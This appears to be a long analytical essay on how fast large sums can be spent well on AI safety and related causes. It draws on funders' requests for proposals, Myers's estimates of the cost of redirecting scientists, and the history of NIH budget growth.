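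Managers are scarce for the reason Penrose gave. A research group that doubles its staff needs people who can set priorities, notice when a project is failing and help junior staff improve. The easiest way to get them is to promote good researchers, who then do less research. Managers hired from elsewhere may know how to run a team but have little idea which of its results matter.

Founders are even harder to produce on demand, because each new organisation needs someone with a good idea who can also recruit and earn people's trust. Leicht, writing about AI policy in Washington, says that good political operatives may be persuaded about policy but don't take orders on tactics. A funder who insists on obedience will therefore have fewer capable founders to choose from.

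The shortage of people who can judge proposals gets worse as the budget grows. Suppose 100 groups apply for grants, 30 with good projects, and reviewers approve 80 percent of the good projects and 10 percent of the bad ones. They fund 24 good projects and 7 bad ones, so 77 percent of their grants go to good projects. News of a much larger budget then attracts 1,000 applicants, but only 60 have good projects. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, they fund 48 good projects and 94 bad ones, so only about a third of their grants go to good projects. Their accuracy would probably fall too, because they would have less time for each application.

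More reviewers would help if the funder could tell which ones were good at the job. But it may take years to find out whether a research grant was a good idea, so a new reviewer can make many decisions before anyone knows how good they were. Experienced staff can check the reviewer's reasoning sooner, but they are already overloaded.

These shortages also affect one another. A training programme that produces fifty researchers achieves little if nobody is available to manage them, and ten excellent founders cannot get funded if no reviewer has time to read their proposals. A funder that removes one bottleneck may get only a small improvement before it runs into the next.

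### What can take large sums quickly

A respirator stockpile needs few of these people. The funder chooses a product, checks its quality and places an order, and buying the second million masks takes no more judgment than buying the first. Manufacturers need time to fill a very large order, but they already know how to make masks. For a stockpile, the 0.25 in the two-year example would be much closer to zero.

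*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, an online forum post, gives guesses at how much money several kinds of spending could absorb.

| Type of spending | Guess at capacity | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Three masks for every person in the United States | About $3 billion, once | The number of people to protect |
| Very high pay to attract AI company staff to safety work | Up to $7 billion a year | Managers, and staff loyalty to their companies |
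| Public awareness campaigns | About $500 million a year | The risk that more would backfire |
| Computing power for safety research | About $100 million a year | Infrastructure, and researchers' ideas for using it |
| US residence permits for foreign safety researchers | About $100 million, once | The number of researchers who need one |

The post's author thought there were much better uses for money at the time and offered these for when the best options had run out. The numbers are rough. The mask figure, for example, is 350 million people times three masks at $3 each. The figure for awareness campaigns is about six times that of the most expensive American campaign the author could find, which was against smoking and cost about $80 million a year. It is also about an eighth of what Coca-Cola spends on advertising.

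The $7 billion in salaries would go to only about 250 people, with 50 earning $100 million a year and 200 earning $10 million. The author calls this the most optimistic case. Meta had made offers of that size to staff at other AI companies, but the author thinks it attracted few of the best. The field could spend billions this way without adding many researchers, so the amount a project can spend is a poor measure of the good it will do.

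The figure for computing power looks low, given how much AI companies spend on it. Safety researchers outside the companies told the author they didn't feel very short of it, while those inside said having so much was very valuable. The author suspects the outsiders haven't imagined what they could do with more. But large experiments take more time and specialised skill to run, so an outside group may need to hire engineers before it can use a bigger computing budget well.

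Some people think AI itself will remove the shortage of researchers. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that if timelines are short, funders should aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety within two or three years, and that automated labour is the obvious way to spend that much. If AI can do good safety research, the field would be able to use far more money, though the people who can check the AI's work could become even scarcer.

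### When extra money makes things worse

Money can do harm even if every organisation that receives it is honest and competent. Clemens and Radelet describe how aid projects can weaken governments by hiring away their most talented staff. A rich new AI safety group can do the same to older groups. The new group will look excellent in its annual report, but the field will have the same number of researchers at higher salaries, and the older groups will have lost people who knew how things worked. Higher pay attracts more people in the long run, so the damage is worst in the first year or two.

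When money is easy to get, people also change what they propose to do. Leicht expects "grifters" to move into AI policy, looking for donors they see as gullible. Honest applicants may describe their work in the terms funders prefer, then feel obliged to do what they described. Aid donors have caused a similar problem by earmarking money for particular activities even when others would do more good, and by expecting governments to change their plans whenever the donors changed theirs.

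An organisation that grows quickly on one funder's money can become dependent on it. It may avoid criticising the funder and may have to close if the funder loses interest. Clemens and Radelet report a related worry that aid makes governments less interested in collecting taxes, though most studies found this effect to be small or negligible. Dependence is probably more dangerous for a charity, since it has no taxes to fall back on.

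A field can also come to depend on a few organisations. Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for blocking many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected the deal, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he calls the groups' decision reasonable in itself, and objects that almost all the organised money for AI safety backed the same strategy. The largest groups have the connections and track records that attract new donors, so rapid growth can make this concentration worse.

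Opponents can also respond to political spending. In the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, Public First, a network of political committees that supports AI safety, backed Alex Bores. Leading the Future, which wants less regulation of AI, spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite $19 million of support. In Leicht's account, the fight made advertisements expensive, annoyed early donors and encouraged politicians to avoid AI altogether. That last effect makes work harder for every other AI safety group in Washington.

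Leicht thinks opponents can often cancel out a large, visible campaign for a fraction of its cost, especially when only a few organisations represent AI safety. He wants a wider range of groups with different politics, partly so that opponents have no single target. Supporters of a concentrated effort disagree. They argue that Democrats will lead on regulation and will need labour unions and child safety groups to build a majority, so splitting the money weakens the only coalition that can win.

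Leicht answers that money is effective at getting politicians to care about an issue but much less effective at getting them elected. The New York race fits this view, but it is weak evidence because Lasher was the favourite from the start and the publicity also raised Bores's profile. Leicht's plan would also need many more experienced operatives, who he agrees are in short supply. But even if he is wrong about the best strategy, a donor who wants to double the largest group's budget should first ask how its opponents will respond.

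### Buying more capacity

A funder can pay to increase absorptive capacity. Clemens and Radelet point out that if aid workers lack refrigerated warehouses for medicine, donors can build some, and if there are too few public health specialists, donors can train more. Training specialists takes longer than building warehouses. *The Absorptive Capacity Limit* also mentions better financial management and simpler procedures for receiving aid.

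Poor countries often host hundreds of visits from aid officials a year, sometimes more than a thousand, which take up the time of the people who should be running the projects. An AI safety group with ten funders has the same problem on a smaller scale. If each funder wants one week of the director's time a year, the group loses ten weeks. A funder can simplify its own procedures fairly quickly. Hewko suggests that aid donors ask for reports once a year instead of every quarter, and this would work just as well for AI safety funders.

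Training researchers is slower and takes time from people who are already scarce. As *How to turn money into AI safety* notes, internships reduce the research output of the people who run them, so funders may need to pay for this work specifically. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and 20 of them spend a year training newcomers. Each trains two people, who then work at half speed for a year and at full speed after that. The field does 80 units of research in year one, 120 in year two and 140 in year three, compared with 100 a year without the training. Its total output catches up by the end of year two and is 40 units ahead a year later.

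Over those three years, the training programme breaks even at a hazard rate of 50 percent a year, so it can be worth running even if the window may close soon. The break-even rate depends heavily on how many good researchers the programme produces. It falls to about 22 percent with one newcomer per trainer, and with one for every five trainers the field is still behind after three years.

New organisations also need time. Leicht thinks a political group can use money well only if it has been around for a while, recruited trusted senior people and tested its messages. Leicht therefore doubts that even a large fund can do much if it is set up shortly before an election. Dierickx and Cool give reputation as one of their main examples of something a firm has to build because it can't buy it.

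Leicht suggests that future donors announce what they want to support before they have the money, so that people can start preparing. An Anthropic employee who can't sell her shares yet could do this now. A new group can't pay its staff with her promise, but he thinks established funders could pay for the first year of work, when the group needs little money and a lot of time.

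## Requests for proposals and people who already have the skills

A funder that publishes a request for proposals (RFP) may also reach people who need little training. A security engineer who breaks into software for a living, or a professor who studies why AI models fail on unusual inputs, already knows much of what a newcomer to AI safety would spend years learning. If they know which problems the funder cares about and can get paid to work on them, some could start within months.

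The time saved matters when the window may close soon. Suppose a student needs eighteen months of training before doing useful research, and a professor needs three months to change topic. If the window has a 20 percent chance of closing each year, it has a 72 percent chance of still being open when the student starts, and a 95 percent chance when the professor does.

*A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), invited applications even from people who had barely thought about its topics. Many researchers had moved into safety work in the previous few years, and the funder thought they had made the switch successfully.

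Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is trying something similar without an RFP. He is founding an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute's goal in September 2026 was to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. No training programme could produce that many experienced mathematicians in a year, though nobody knows yet how useful they will be for AI safety.

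### From a published list to a payment

Before a funder opens a request for proposals, its staff write down what they want to fund. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, starred its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others. A list like this saves applicants from guessing, but it also reflects who wrote it. Open Philanthropy said its list leaned toward areas its evaluators knew well.

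Applicants then send an expression of interest (EOI). Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance suggested spending no more than an hour on this. Staff asked promising applicants for a full proposal, which they expected to take another two to six hours. If that looked good too, a staff member investigated the grant, discussed changes with the applicant and settled the budget. In the AI safety RFP, investigating a small grant was likely to require only a short video call and some written information. Lawyers had to complete their checks before any money went out.

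Other funders follow much the same steps. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, an RFP from autumn 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The table compares it with three RFPs from Coefficient Giving, including its *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity.

| RFP | First application | Target for first reply | Target for a decision |
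|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, closed April 2025 | 300 words | 2 weeks | About 2 months after applying |
| AI governance, closed January 2026 | About 1 hour | 3 weeks, usually 1 | Up to 3 weeks after the full proposal, then an investigation |
| Biosecurity, closed May 2026 | Up to 500 words | End of June 2026 | After 1 to 2 months of investigation |
| Middle powers, closed October 2026 | Under 1 hour | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

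These are the funders' targets, and applicants may have waited longer. Someone who applied to the biosecurity RFP on its last day, 11 May, could have waited until the end of August for a decision even if everything went to plan. Funders can move much faster when they already know what they want. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, its head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

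### What the RFPs paid for

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on its AI safety request for proposals over five months, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for computing, a project of up to two years, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organisation.

If grants from the RFP totalled exactly the planned $40 million, they made up about 11 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. They would explain at most 22 percent of the increase over 2024, so most of the growth must have come from other funding, such as larger grants to organisations the funder already knew.

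The biosecurity team planned to direct over $100 million in 2026 across all its grants, and Coefficient Giving didn't set a separate sum for the RFP. Coefficient Giving wanted work on protective equipment and clean air, safeguards against misuse of biology, policy, and recruiting people to the field. It especially encouraged applicants who would judge themselves by a concrete real-world result. Both announcements describe plans, so they don't show how many applicants changed field or how valuable their work was.

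In 2025, Coefficient Giving ran a smaller RFP for organisations that raise money for cost-effective charities. It received about 40 applications and recommended 11 grants. The ten organisations it funded reported moving about $14 million that year. After adjusting for the quality of the charities and for donations that would have happened anyway, Coefficient Giving estimated a return of about five dollars for each dollar it spent. Its whole effective-giving portfolio returned about five or six, so the grantees it found through the RFP were roughly as good as the existing ones. But they were small compared with the whole portfolio, which moved about $300 million.

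The RFP also helped the team attract other donors, compare organisations and find some it would otherwise have missed. But the team was mostly finding people who were already doing the work, which is easier than persuading a virologist or a programmer to change fields. Fundraisers can also count their results within a year, which AI safety researchers usually can't do.

The fivefold return is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the team should spend more. One commenter on its report warned that the last part of an organisation's budget could do no good even when the average return is high. Another replied that returns can rise with size, since a fundraising group might need a large budget before it can afford a good website. A funder has to find out how an organisation's returns change with size before offering it a bigger grant.

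### How much it costs to change a scientist's direction

The best evidence on whether researchers will switch topics for money comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also sets aside sums, typically $2 million to $3 million, for narrow topics such as pediatric brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to make a scientist change topics.

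Myers first had to measure how far each scientist would need to move. He used an algorithm that compares the text of a scientist's earlier publications with the text describing the competition. For each topic j in a document a, it calculates a weight

w(j, a) = λ(j, a) × √(1/f(j)),

where λ depends on how often the topic appears in that document and f is how common the topic is everywhere. The similarity of documents a and b is then

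Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

added up over all topics. Two papers that both use a rare term many times therefore get a high score, while sharing a common word like "patient" counts for little.

He then looked at who entered which competitions. In his model, a scientist's expected gain from entering is her expected benefit minus the cost. The benefit depends on the money on offer and the number of likely competitors, and both benefit and cost depend on how similar the topic is to her earlier work. If scientists near a topic enter for a small sum and those further away enter only for a large one, the difference between the sums shows how much they dislike changing topics.

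Scientists strongly dislike changing the direction of their research. A change of one standard deviation in similarity required a fourfold increase in expected funding, or about an extra $1 million a year, according to a working paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). *Scientist led or mission oriented* gives Myers's (2019) estimate for a 30 percent change of direction as roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. Changes of direction that large are common in the data.

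One standard deviation is also a small change of topic. Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A likely next project would be a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to the team's old work would be a dengue vaccine, also in monkeys. Someone outside the field might not see why one should cost four times as much as the other.

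Similarity to an RFP's topic affected who entered much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An RFP may therefore mostly find people who are already close to its topic.

Scientists also respond to their chance of winning. Suppose a $500,000 grant has a 20 percent acceptance rate, so an application is worth $100,000 on average. To quadruple that, the funder could offer $2 million at the same odds, or keep the grant at $500,000 and accept 80 percent of applicants. A famous RFP with thousands of applicants gives each of them little reason to switch, even if the grants are large.

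Myers also checked whether the winners did what the NIH paid for. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four or five years.

That is discouraging for a funder trying to build a permanent field, but a funder who thinks the important decisions will happen before 2030 doesn't need researchers to stay past then.

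The cost of switching could be lower in AI. Medical researchers own specialised equipment, often worth more than $100,000 apiece, while many AI researchers can use the same rented computers for a different question. But AI companies compete for these researchers, so a funder may have to pay more to attract them. The NIH also uses its targeted competitions partly to fund topics that scientists have neglected, which may be less appealing than average. Congress requests some topics too, and scientists may like those better, so it isn't clear whether Myers's estimate would be too high or too low for AI.

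A fourfold increase isn't all wasted, because the money still buys research. The working paper found that targeted and untargeted grants had similar costs and benefits. The published article is a little more favourable to targeted grants, suggesting that they may attract more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than cover the cost of switching.

Some researchers are also easier to draw into new topics than others. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) tracked the changing interests of high-energy physicists. Those whose collaborators gave them access to a wider range of expertise changed their interests more, while those with larger networks tended to keep the same ones. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to judge an RFP by how many famous professors it attracts, since those professors may have the most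 to lose by changing topics.

### Old work under a new description

Applicants can also get the money without changing what they work on. A researcher who studies how to make image classifiers more reliable might describe the same project as AI safety. Sometimes this is fair, because the work was already useful for safety and the researcher just hadn't heard of the funder. It is a problem when the new description makes the work sound more useful than it is.

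A grant for useful work may add nothing if the work would have happened anyway. Suppose a funder pays for ten good projects at $1 million each, and other funders would have paid for four of them. The funder has spent $10 million to get six extra projects, or about $1.7 million per extra project. The effective cost is lower if the other funders spend the money they save on something equally good.

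*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared programmes in the European Union and at the NIH. Funding policies clearly changed the projects that won grants, but had a more moderate effect on the papers that came out of them. This could be because researchers relabelled existing work to suit the funder, or because they honestly attempted new work that was harder than expected. The explanation given in the study is closer to the second.

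NIH research as a whole became more clinical over 32 years, while the agency's calls for proposals increasingly asked for research on people. But *A thirty-year trend of increasing clinical orientation* can't establish that the calls caused the change, because the research was already becoming more clinical in the late 1980s and the text of the calls is only available electronically from 1995.

*'Science by consensus' impedes scientific creativity and progress*, an opinion piece, claims more bluntly that scientists may use one grant to gather early results for their next application, and that some of the experiments they described to win the first grant never happen. The writers had failed for years to get funding for a cancer therapy, so they had reason to be annoyed with the system. Myers's comparison of winners and losers is better evidence, and it suggests that targeted grants do change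 what scientists publish, at least for a while.

Funders can't easily avoid the problem by listing better topics, because the closer a topic is to what people already do, the more of them will apply and the less a grant is likely to change what they do. Staff can at least compare a proposal with the applicant's last few papers and ask what would be different without the grant.

A funder can also pay for the move into a new field. Myers knew of no grant from a major science agency meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Open Philanthropy had a separate programme that paid individuals to change career, and its AI safety RFP offered start-up money to new professors. New professors may be good people to approach, since they haven't yet bought much equipment or hired a large team to work on something else.

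### What rejected applicants lose

Most applicants to a popular call for proposals get nothing. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Astral Codex Ten's small-grants programme, which covers many causes, funded 42 of 654 applications (6.4 percent). That is about fifteen rejections for every grant, compared with fewer than three for every grant recommended under the effective-giving RFP.

The cost depends on how much each applicant has to write. If all 654 had spent five hours on a full proposal, the 612 unsuccessful ones would have spent 3,060 hours, or 73 hours for each grant made. At $100 an hour, that is $7,300 of unsuccessful applicants' time per grant. This equals about 15 percent of a $50,000 grant, a common size in the ACX programme, but less than 1 percent of a $1 million grant.

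An EOI saves most of this time. If everyone spends one hour on it and only a fifth spend four more on a proposal, unsuccessful applicants lose 968 hours, or 23 hours per grant instead of 73. Reviewers save time as well, although they would still spend 204 hours on rejections at 20 minutes each.

Short forms attract more applicants, which makes more work for staff. Open Philanthropy wanted more applicants in 2025. It told people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, partly because it wanted to learn how much demand there was. A funder whose staff are already overloaded might want fewer.

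Applicants also repeat much of the work for other funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes groups that apply to five funders and answer the same questions on five slightly different forms. Funders can reduce this repetition by sharing applications. In its AI governance RFP, Coefficient Giving offered to share them with more than twenty other philanthropists. At the NIH, scientists who lose a targeted competition can revise the proposal and submit it as an ordinary application, so the first attempt isn't wholly wasted.

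Astral Codex Ten turned down many good ideas because of conflicts of interest, lack of money or lack of time to evaluate them properly, so a low acceptance rate doesn't mean that the rejected applications were bad. More money would have removed only some of these obstacles.

### Why Coefficient Giving closed an RFP it liked

Coefficient Giving had hoped to keep its AI governance RFP open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. It said it wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps and fill them, which left fewer people to read applications, although it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected its giving in the area to keep growing.

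The decision makes sense if staff time is scarcer than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but that most of this spending depends on a tiny number of advisers. To use invented numbers, an adviser might need 40 hours for each grant made through an RFP, including time spent on rejections, and 100 hours to find a founder and help create a project. Active grantmaking would then be a better use of her time if each project did more than two and a half times as much good as an RFP grant. Active grantmaking may also spend less money, so a funder that measured itself by how much it gave away would choose wrongly.

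Funders also can't use an RFP to find a project that nobody has thought of proposing. Coefficient Giving discouraged applicants to the AI governance RFP from founding new organisations with broad aims. For similar reasons, it doesn't plan a dedicated RFP for charity incubators, which train founders and help them start new charities. It thinks there are few credible incubators, and that building a good one is so hard that an open call is unlikely to turn up more.

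The size of first grants also limits how fast a budget can grow. In AI governance, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year and give more after seeing results. To add $500 million a year through first grants of that size, a funder would need at least 250 of them. It could make far fewer grants if it gave larger ones to organisations it already trusted, but then it would depend on those organisations being able to grow.

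A weakness of active grantmaking is that staff tend to find people they already know or can easily hear about. Small projects and independent researchers could fall outside the established funders' networks, a concern raised in *We're building grantmaking.ai*. Coefficient Giving still uses open calls, and opened its biosecurity RFP in 2026 even after closing the one on AI governance. Its effective-giving team planned two to four calls that year.

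### Calls for founders and new funds

Some requests for proposals (RFPs) try to create organisations that can use more money later. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find people who would found AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. The team takes applications, but it also employs talent scouts, pays a bounty for referring a successful founder and contacts promising people directly, so the project is partly an RFP and partly active grantmaking.

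The sums are much larger than in the earlier RFPs. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to build the organisation over another 18 to 36 months. Organisations with excellent teams can ask for $20 million to more than $200 million. Strong candidates may go straight to a short pitch meeting. The team doesn't promise everyone a reply, and it automatically filters out submissions that seem to be written by AI or have nothing to do with catastrophic risks.

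A founder who used all the time allowed for the first two stages would take 27 to 54 months. At a hazard rate of 20 percent a year, the chance that the window is still open is 61 percent after 27 months and 37 percent after 54. But Coefficient Giving lets founders apply for the next stage as soon as their work is going well, perhaps after three months. For a donor who expects AGI within a few years, that rule may matter more than the size of the grants.

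Many of the people Coefficient Giving hopes to attract work at the leading AI companies. Because their work is already close to the subject, Myers's estimates suggest they should be much easier to persuade to switch than outsiders. But starting an organisation is a bigger change than starting a different project, and someone who is good at training AI models may be bad at managing people. Coefficient Giving will pay competitive salaries, which removes one reason not to start an organisation.

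Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for Launchpad Funds, which covers global health and wellbeing, tries to relieve the shortage of grantmakers by finding people who can run a fund devoted to one problem, such as lead poisoning, and make grants to other organisations. Someone with an idea could ask for $200,000 to $10 million over at most two years. A more established fund could ask for $10 million to $50 million or more over at most three years. Coefficient Giving expected to make at least ten grants of the first kind and three of the second, which would total at least $32 million.

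The aim is to have funds that can each use at least $100 million well over the next three to five years, including money from other donors. Coefficient Giving considers money well used if it returns at least 1,000 times the amount spent, which is apparently half the bar that Forbes India reported. At that rate, $100 million should do $100 billion worth of good. Coefficient Giving values an extra year of healthy life at $100,000, so the fund would have to add a million such years.

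If these funds work, their managers will investigate grants that Coefficient Giving's staff would otherwise have to investigate themselves, but first the staff have to choose the managers. Applicants had to send about 1,300 words by 2 October 2026. Coefficient Giving aimed to finish deciding on the smaller grants by 15 December and on the larger ones, for which it expected several rounds of conversation, by 1 May 2027. The new funds would then still have to find projects to support.

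## What happened when research funding grew quickly

Nobody will be able to tell for years whether Coefficient Giving's new funds have worked. Much of the best evidence on fast growth comes from American medical research, where budgets have jumped several times. The NIH's budget doubled in the five years from 1998, and the agency received a large one-off sum in 2009. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a small private fund paid scientists within days, and the federal government paid companies to make vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

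### A budget that doubled and then stopped

In 1998 members of both parties in Congress wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Freeman and Van Reenen examined the results in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) because President Bush had since proposed a similar doubling for physics and related fields.

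The NIH's yearly spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, or roughly 14 percent a year. After inflation it rose by 76 percent, compared with 40 percent over the whole previous decade. Growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, and the budget didn't grow at all in the next two years. By 2007 it was worth 6.6 percent less than in 2004 after adjusting for general inflation, or 10.9 percent less after adjusting for the cost of medical research, which rose faster.

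Most scientists who run an academic medical laboratory depend on an NIH grant called the R01. The table shows what happened to applications for R01s and equivalent grants.

| Year | Applications | Grants | Success rate | Grants to first-time winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 20,483 | 6,327 | 31% | 1,545 |
| 2003 | 24,702 | 7,450 | 30% | 1,720 |
| 2006 | 29,221 | 6,061 | 21% | 1,384 |

By 2006 the NIH was making fewer R01 grants than before its budget doubling, even though its budget was almost twice as large. One reason is that the grants had become bigger. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new R01 projects it funded each year rose by 30 percent, while their average size rose by 59 percent, from about $217,000 to $345,000. Some of the increase in size was due to inflation.

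Academic medical centres expanded and laboratories hired. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs in someone else's laboratory) rose quickly, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought at most 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s could expect to do academic research. The imbalance between postdocs and academic jobs was already large before 1998, so the doubling didn't create it.

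### Why applicants were worse off afterward

Freeman and Van Reenen explain part of the trouble with a formula that economists normally use for investment in factories. If K is the number of working researchers, I is the number of newcomers and δ is the share who leave each year, then

K(this year) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year).

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 1,500 in five years, it must take on 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that it needs only 75 a year, so more than half the openings disappear even though nobody has cut the field's funding. If the same growth takes twenty years, the field needs 99 newcomers in the last year, so the drop to 75 is much smaller.

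The same thing can happen to grants. Suppose an agency has 1,000 five-year grants running. Each year 200 end and it makes 200 new ones, choosing from 800 applications. It then doubles its budget in five equal steps.

1. In each year of the rise the agency makes 400 new grants: 200 to replace those that ended and 200 with the new money. Applications double to 1,600, so the success rate stays at 25 percent.
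2. Each grant pays for one trainee, who is ready to apply for her own grant when it ends.
3. The budget stops growing just as the first 400 grants end, so the agency can still make 400 new ones a year.
4. Those grants have also trained 400 new applicants a year. Only about 200 older scientists retire each year, because they belong to the smaller generation from before the rise, so applications grow by 200 a year.
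5. Three years later, 2,200 applications compete for 400 grants and the success rate is 18 percent. If costs have risen by 3 percent a year, the same money pays for about 366 grants and the rate is below 17 percent.

A faster rise would be worse. If the agency doubled its budget in a single year, it would make 1,200 new grants that year and only 200 in each of the next four. A scientist who applied a year later would find a sixth as many new grants. Any funder that makes multi-year grants with a sudden inflow of money has this problem, even if its budget never falls.

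NIH applicants then made the competition worse by applying more often. A laboratory with staff to pay can't safely rely on one proposal. In 1997, 55 percent of the scientists who won new R01 projects had succeeded with the first version of their proposal. By 2007 only 28 percent had, and each revision could delay a project by perhaps a year. The scientists writing these extra proposals also reviewed each other's, so they had less time for reviewing.

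The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research outside medicine, increased its average grant by 72 percent between 1997 and 2006 so that scientists would spend less time applying. But applications rose by 58 percent while the number of grants rose by only 13 percent, so the success rate fell from 30 to 21 percent.

The pressure on medical research funding lasted well beyond 2007. At the NIH's heart institute, the number of applicants kept rising while the number of grants stayed the same, according to *Shifting Demographics among Research Project Grant Awardees*.

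### Whether the doubling bought more science

The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Biology and medicine didn't gain a larger share of American scientific papers, despite getting a larger share of the basic research budget. Freeman and Van Reenen think the NIH would probably have got more science if its budget had grown more evenly. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened if the budget hadn't doubled, and that counting papers misses any improvement in their quality.

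Jacob and Lefgren compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000, and estimated that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional paper over five years, an increase of 7 percent. They suggest that scientists who were turned down found money elsewhere. If so, the estimate can't be used to judge the NIH's whole budget, because if the NIH halved its spending, thousands of scientists would be competing for that other money at once.

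The most discouraging result comes from *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (Lerchenmueller 2018), a working paper that follows scientists who won their first R01. It compares those who won before the doubling with those who won toward the end of it, and matches both groups with similar scientists who had not yet won, for a total of 14,547 people. After adjusting for the matched scientists, it finds that the later winners published 14 percent fewer papers in the five years after their award, with 16 percent fewer citations and 9 percent less novelty. The drop was largest among the most capable fifth. Lerchenmueller concludes that leading scientists turned to safer work when money became easier to get, and that the NIH wasn't choosing worse projects.

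This result is weak evidence that generous funding itself makes scientists timid, because there are other explanations. The later winners did much of their funded work after 2003, when funding had stopped growing and laboratories were struggling to renew their grants. Their lead over the matched scientists could also have shrunk because the matched scientists found it easier to get money elsewhere.

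Most of the harm Freeman and Van Reenen describe would come too late to matter to a donor who expects to have little time left to prevent a catastrophe. They judged the NIH by whether it built a larger research system that could last, and the crisis for young scientists came after the budget had risen. But such a donor would still want a burst of useful work while the budget was growing, and paper counts don't clearly show one.

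### Two years of stimulus money

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years. That added about a fifth to its normal budget each year. Congress wanted agencies to start spending as quickly as possible because the money was mainly meant to create jobs.

The NIH gave outside researchers $8.97 billion of its stimulus money. This included $1.93 billion for projects it was already funding, $2.71 billion for competitions created for the stimulus, and $1.73 billion for proposals that its reviewers had judged worth funding but that it hadn't been able to afford.

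The best-known new competition, the Challenge Grants, drew far more applications than the NIH could comfortably handle. About 20,000 arrived by the April deadline, for at least $200 million in grants (NIH 2009). The agency's review centre normally handled 16,000 applications in a round with about 8,000 reviewers, but it now expected to handle 40,000 with 28,000 reviewers. According to the Center for Scientific Review's *Challenge Grant Applications Challenge CSR*, staff had half the usual time because the awards had to go out by the end of September.

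Only 3 to 4 percent of the applicants got a grant. If each application took 50 hours to write, the applicants together spent a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that time was worth $100 million, half the minimum the NIH planned to give away.

The NIH was able to find 18,000 extra reviewers within months because American universities employ many scientists who can judge medical research proposals. A funder in a small new field has no comparable pool of reviewers.

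Short deadlines also limited what scientists could do with the money. An official quoted in The Rheumatologist said it usually takes 18 months to design a clinical trial and get it approved before the first patient can join. The NIH therefore discouraged applicants from proposing trials. Staff at the heart institute asked scientists who had planned four- or five-year projects to cut them to two years. A funder in a hurry may therefore miss the most important work because it doesn't fit the deadline.

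### What the extra grants produced

The NIH ranks proposals by their review scores and funds them until the money runs out. The stimulus let it also fund proposals that had just missed out, which gave economists something close to an experiment. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these extra projects with 9,866 that the agency had funded as usual under the same calls for proposals. They divided the citations of each project's most cited paper by the project's cost.

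By this measure the extra projects did 13.8 percent worse. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but no less likely to produce at least one paper. Many of the extra projects had started later, so Park and colleagues repeated the comparison for projects that began in the same five months of 2009. The extra projects still did 14 to 19 percent worse on citations. Most of the original gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences such as team size, the team's recent funding and its institution's record.

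This is a fairly small loss for such a sudden increase. Under the break-even rule, a funder with a 7 percent return and a 20 percent hazard rate loses about as much by waiting a year. But 13.8 percent is an average, and the last projects the NIH added were probably weaker than the typical extra one. However, the ordinary group included the NIH's best projects, so the extra ones look worse than they would if the comparison covered only projects just above and just below the cut-off. Park and colleagues couldn't make that comparison because they didn't have the review scores.

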